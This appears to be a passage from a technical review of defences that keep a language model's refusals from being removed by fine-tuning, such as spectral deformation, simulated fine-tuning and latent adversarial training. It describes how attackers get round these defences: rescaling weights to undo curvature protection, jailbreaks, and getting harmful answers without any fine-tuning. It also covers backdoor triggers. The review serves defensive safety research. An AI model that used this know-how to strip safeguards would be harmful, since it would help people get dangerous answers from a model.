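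On an unlearned Llama 3.1 model with a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt at relearning diverged, at all five step sizes. Biology scores stayed near 20 per cent, and the models lost much of their general language ability. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success for the defender, because the attacker ends up with a broken model. Resisting fine-tuning on harmful answers took a larger multiplier. A multiplier that was too small could even speed up fine-tuning, so developers have to test the setting on their own model.

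Spectral deformation blocks both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, so it suits only finished models that the developer wants nobody, including customers, to adapt. Blocking only harmful fine-tuning would require tying the high curvature to harmful data, which Rosati and colleagues leave to future work.

They also prove that an attacker who understands their method can restore fast training, using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. On a model with 360 million weights, undoing multipliers of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million took about 4, 6 and 10 times as many parameters as the protected model had. Even at the largest multiplier, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

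They show that, under standard assumptions, a method can raise curvature without limit only by rescaling the weight matrices, so the same attack works on any safeguard of this kind. They conclude that slowing training can prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money, but cannot stop well-resourced attackers.

### Other bounded sets

A weight ball and a list of simulated attacks also cover a limited set of changes. As with LAT, a developer can check whether a particular fine-tuning run falls inside that set.

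| Training | Weight changes it covers | What to compare after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Weight ball | Any change no longer than ρ | The length of the weight change and ρ |
| Simulated fine-tuning | Runs similar to the simulated ones | The data, objective, optimiser and number of steps in the real and simulated runs |
| Spectral deformation | Gradient training on the model as released | The layers of the fine-tuned model and those of the released one |

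Checking whether a fine-tuned model lies within a weight ball takes one calculation. But the radius ρ is meaningful only for the current scale of the weights, so a value that is adequate for one version of a model can be far too small for a rescaled version that behaves identically.

Nobody knows exactly how closely simulated fine-tuning must match real fine-tuning to protect against it, but the PATCHER results give some idea of how quickly protection fades as the two differ more. PATCHER trained against harmful examples from BeaverTails. When the real fine-tuning also used BeaverTails, PATCHER's AdvBench rate was 18.2 per cent, against 56.0 for ordinary refusal training. With harmful examples from a second collection, the rates were 37.1 and 70.4. With a third, they were 71.4 and 76.1, so most of the benefit was gone.

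None of the three sets includes every way of tampering. Kuo and colleagues showed that TAR models can give harmful answers without any fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, since someone running a model on their own machine can change its prompts or activations much more easily than they can fine-tune it.

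Qi and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit their claims to a stated threat model and to test thoroughly within it. They compare this to safe ratings. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but not that it would withstand an hour or a different set of tools. A similar claim for a language model would state the number of steps and examples, the kinds of fine-tuning tried, the number of random seeds and the worst result.

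### When to use latent adversarial training

LAT is a sensible choice when only the developer can change the weights, because prompts are then the main threat and LAT gives some protection against them. Training against weight changes as well would help such a developer mainly if the weights were stolen or leaked.

LAT also suits a developer who suspects that a model has a hidden trigger but does not know what it is, as in the backdoor experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues. PATCHER and TAR simulate later changes to the weights, whereas a backdoor is already in the weights.

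Weight-based training may rival LAT as a defence against jailbreak prompts. In one comparison, three kinds of jailbreak succeeded 15.0, 1.5 and 53.5 per cent of the time against PATCHER, and 47.0, 6.5 and 55.0 per cent against LAT. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced PATCHER, and the paper does not report how the LAT model fared under fine-tuning. The result justifies testing both methods, but not yet replacing LAT.

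A company that sells fine-tuning can protect the model's refusals during the customer's run. In Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, the company records the activations that harmful prompts and refusals produce at each weight matrix and finds the main directions in which they vary. It rewrites the matrix in terms of these directions, freezes the entries that matter most for refusals, and lets fine-tuning change the rest.

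Fine-tuning a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights on an ordinary task without this protection gave an average score of 53.8 for unsafe answers. Freezing 10 per cent of the rewritten entries reduced the score to 14.7, while freezing half of the ordinary weights reduced it only to 18.4. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can use LAT for the prompts that customers' users will send, restrict the fine-tuning in this way, and test every customer's model for refusals before it goes into service.

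LAT is still useful for open-weight models, which face prompts as well as fine-tuning, but developers need another defense against fine-tuning. Simulated fine-tuning is best suited to cases where customers weaken refusals by accident, because their runs are short and contain little harmful data. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data has held up longer than safeguards added afterwards. Neither method would stop a determined attacker with enough data and computing power.

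A developer can combine LAT with simulated fine-tuning by running them together or in sequence. Running them together means perturbing the activations of the model at its attacked weights θ + δ, which adds an activation search to each update. Akram and colleagues had mixed results when they combined Vaccine with a simulated harmful update. Running them in sequence is simpler, but the second stage is itself a fine-tuning run that changes the weights the first stage trained. The developer should therefore repeat the jailbreak and fine-tuning tests on the final model and compare it with models trained using only one of the two methods.
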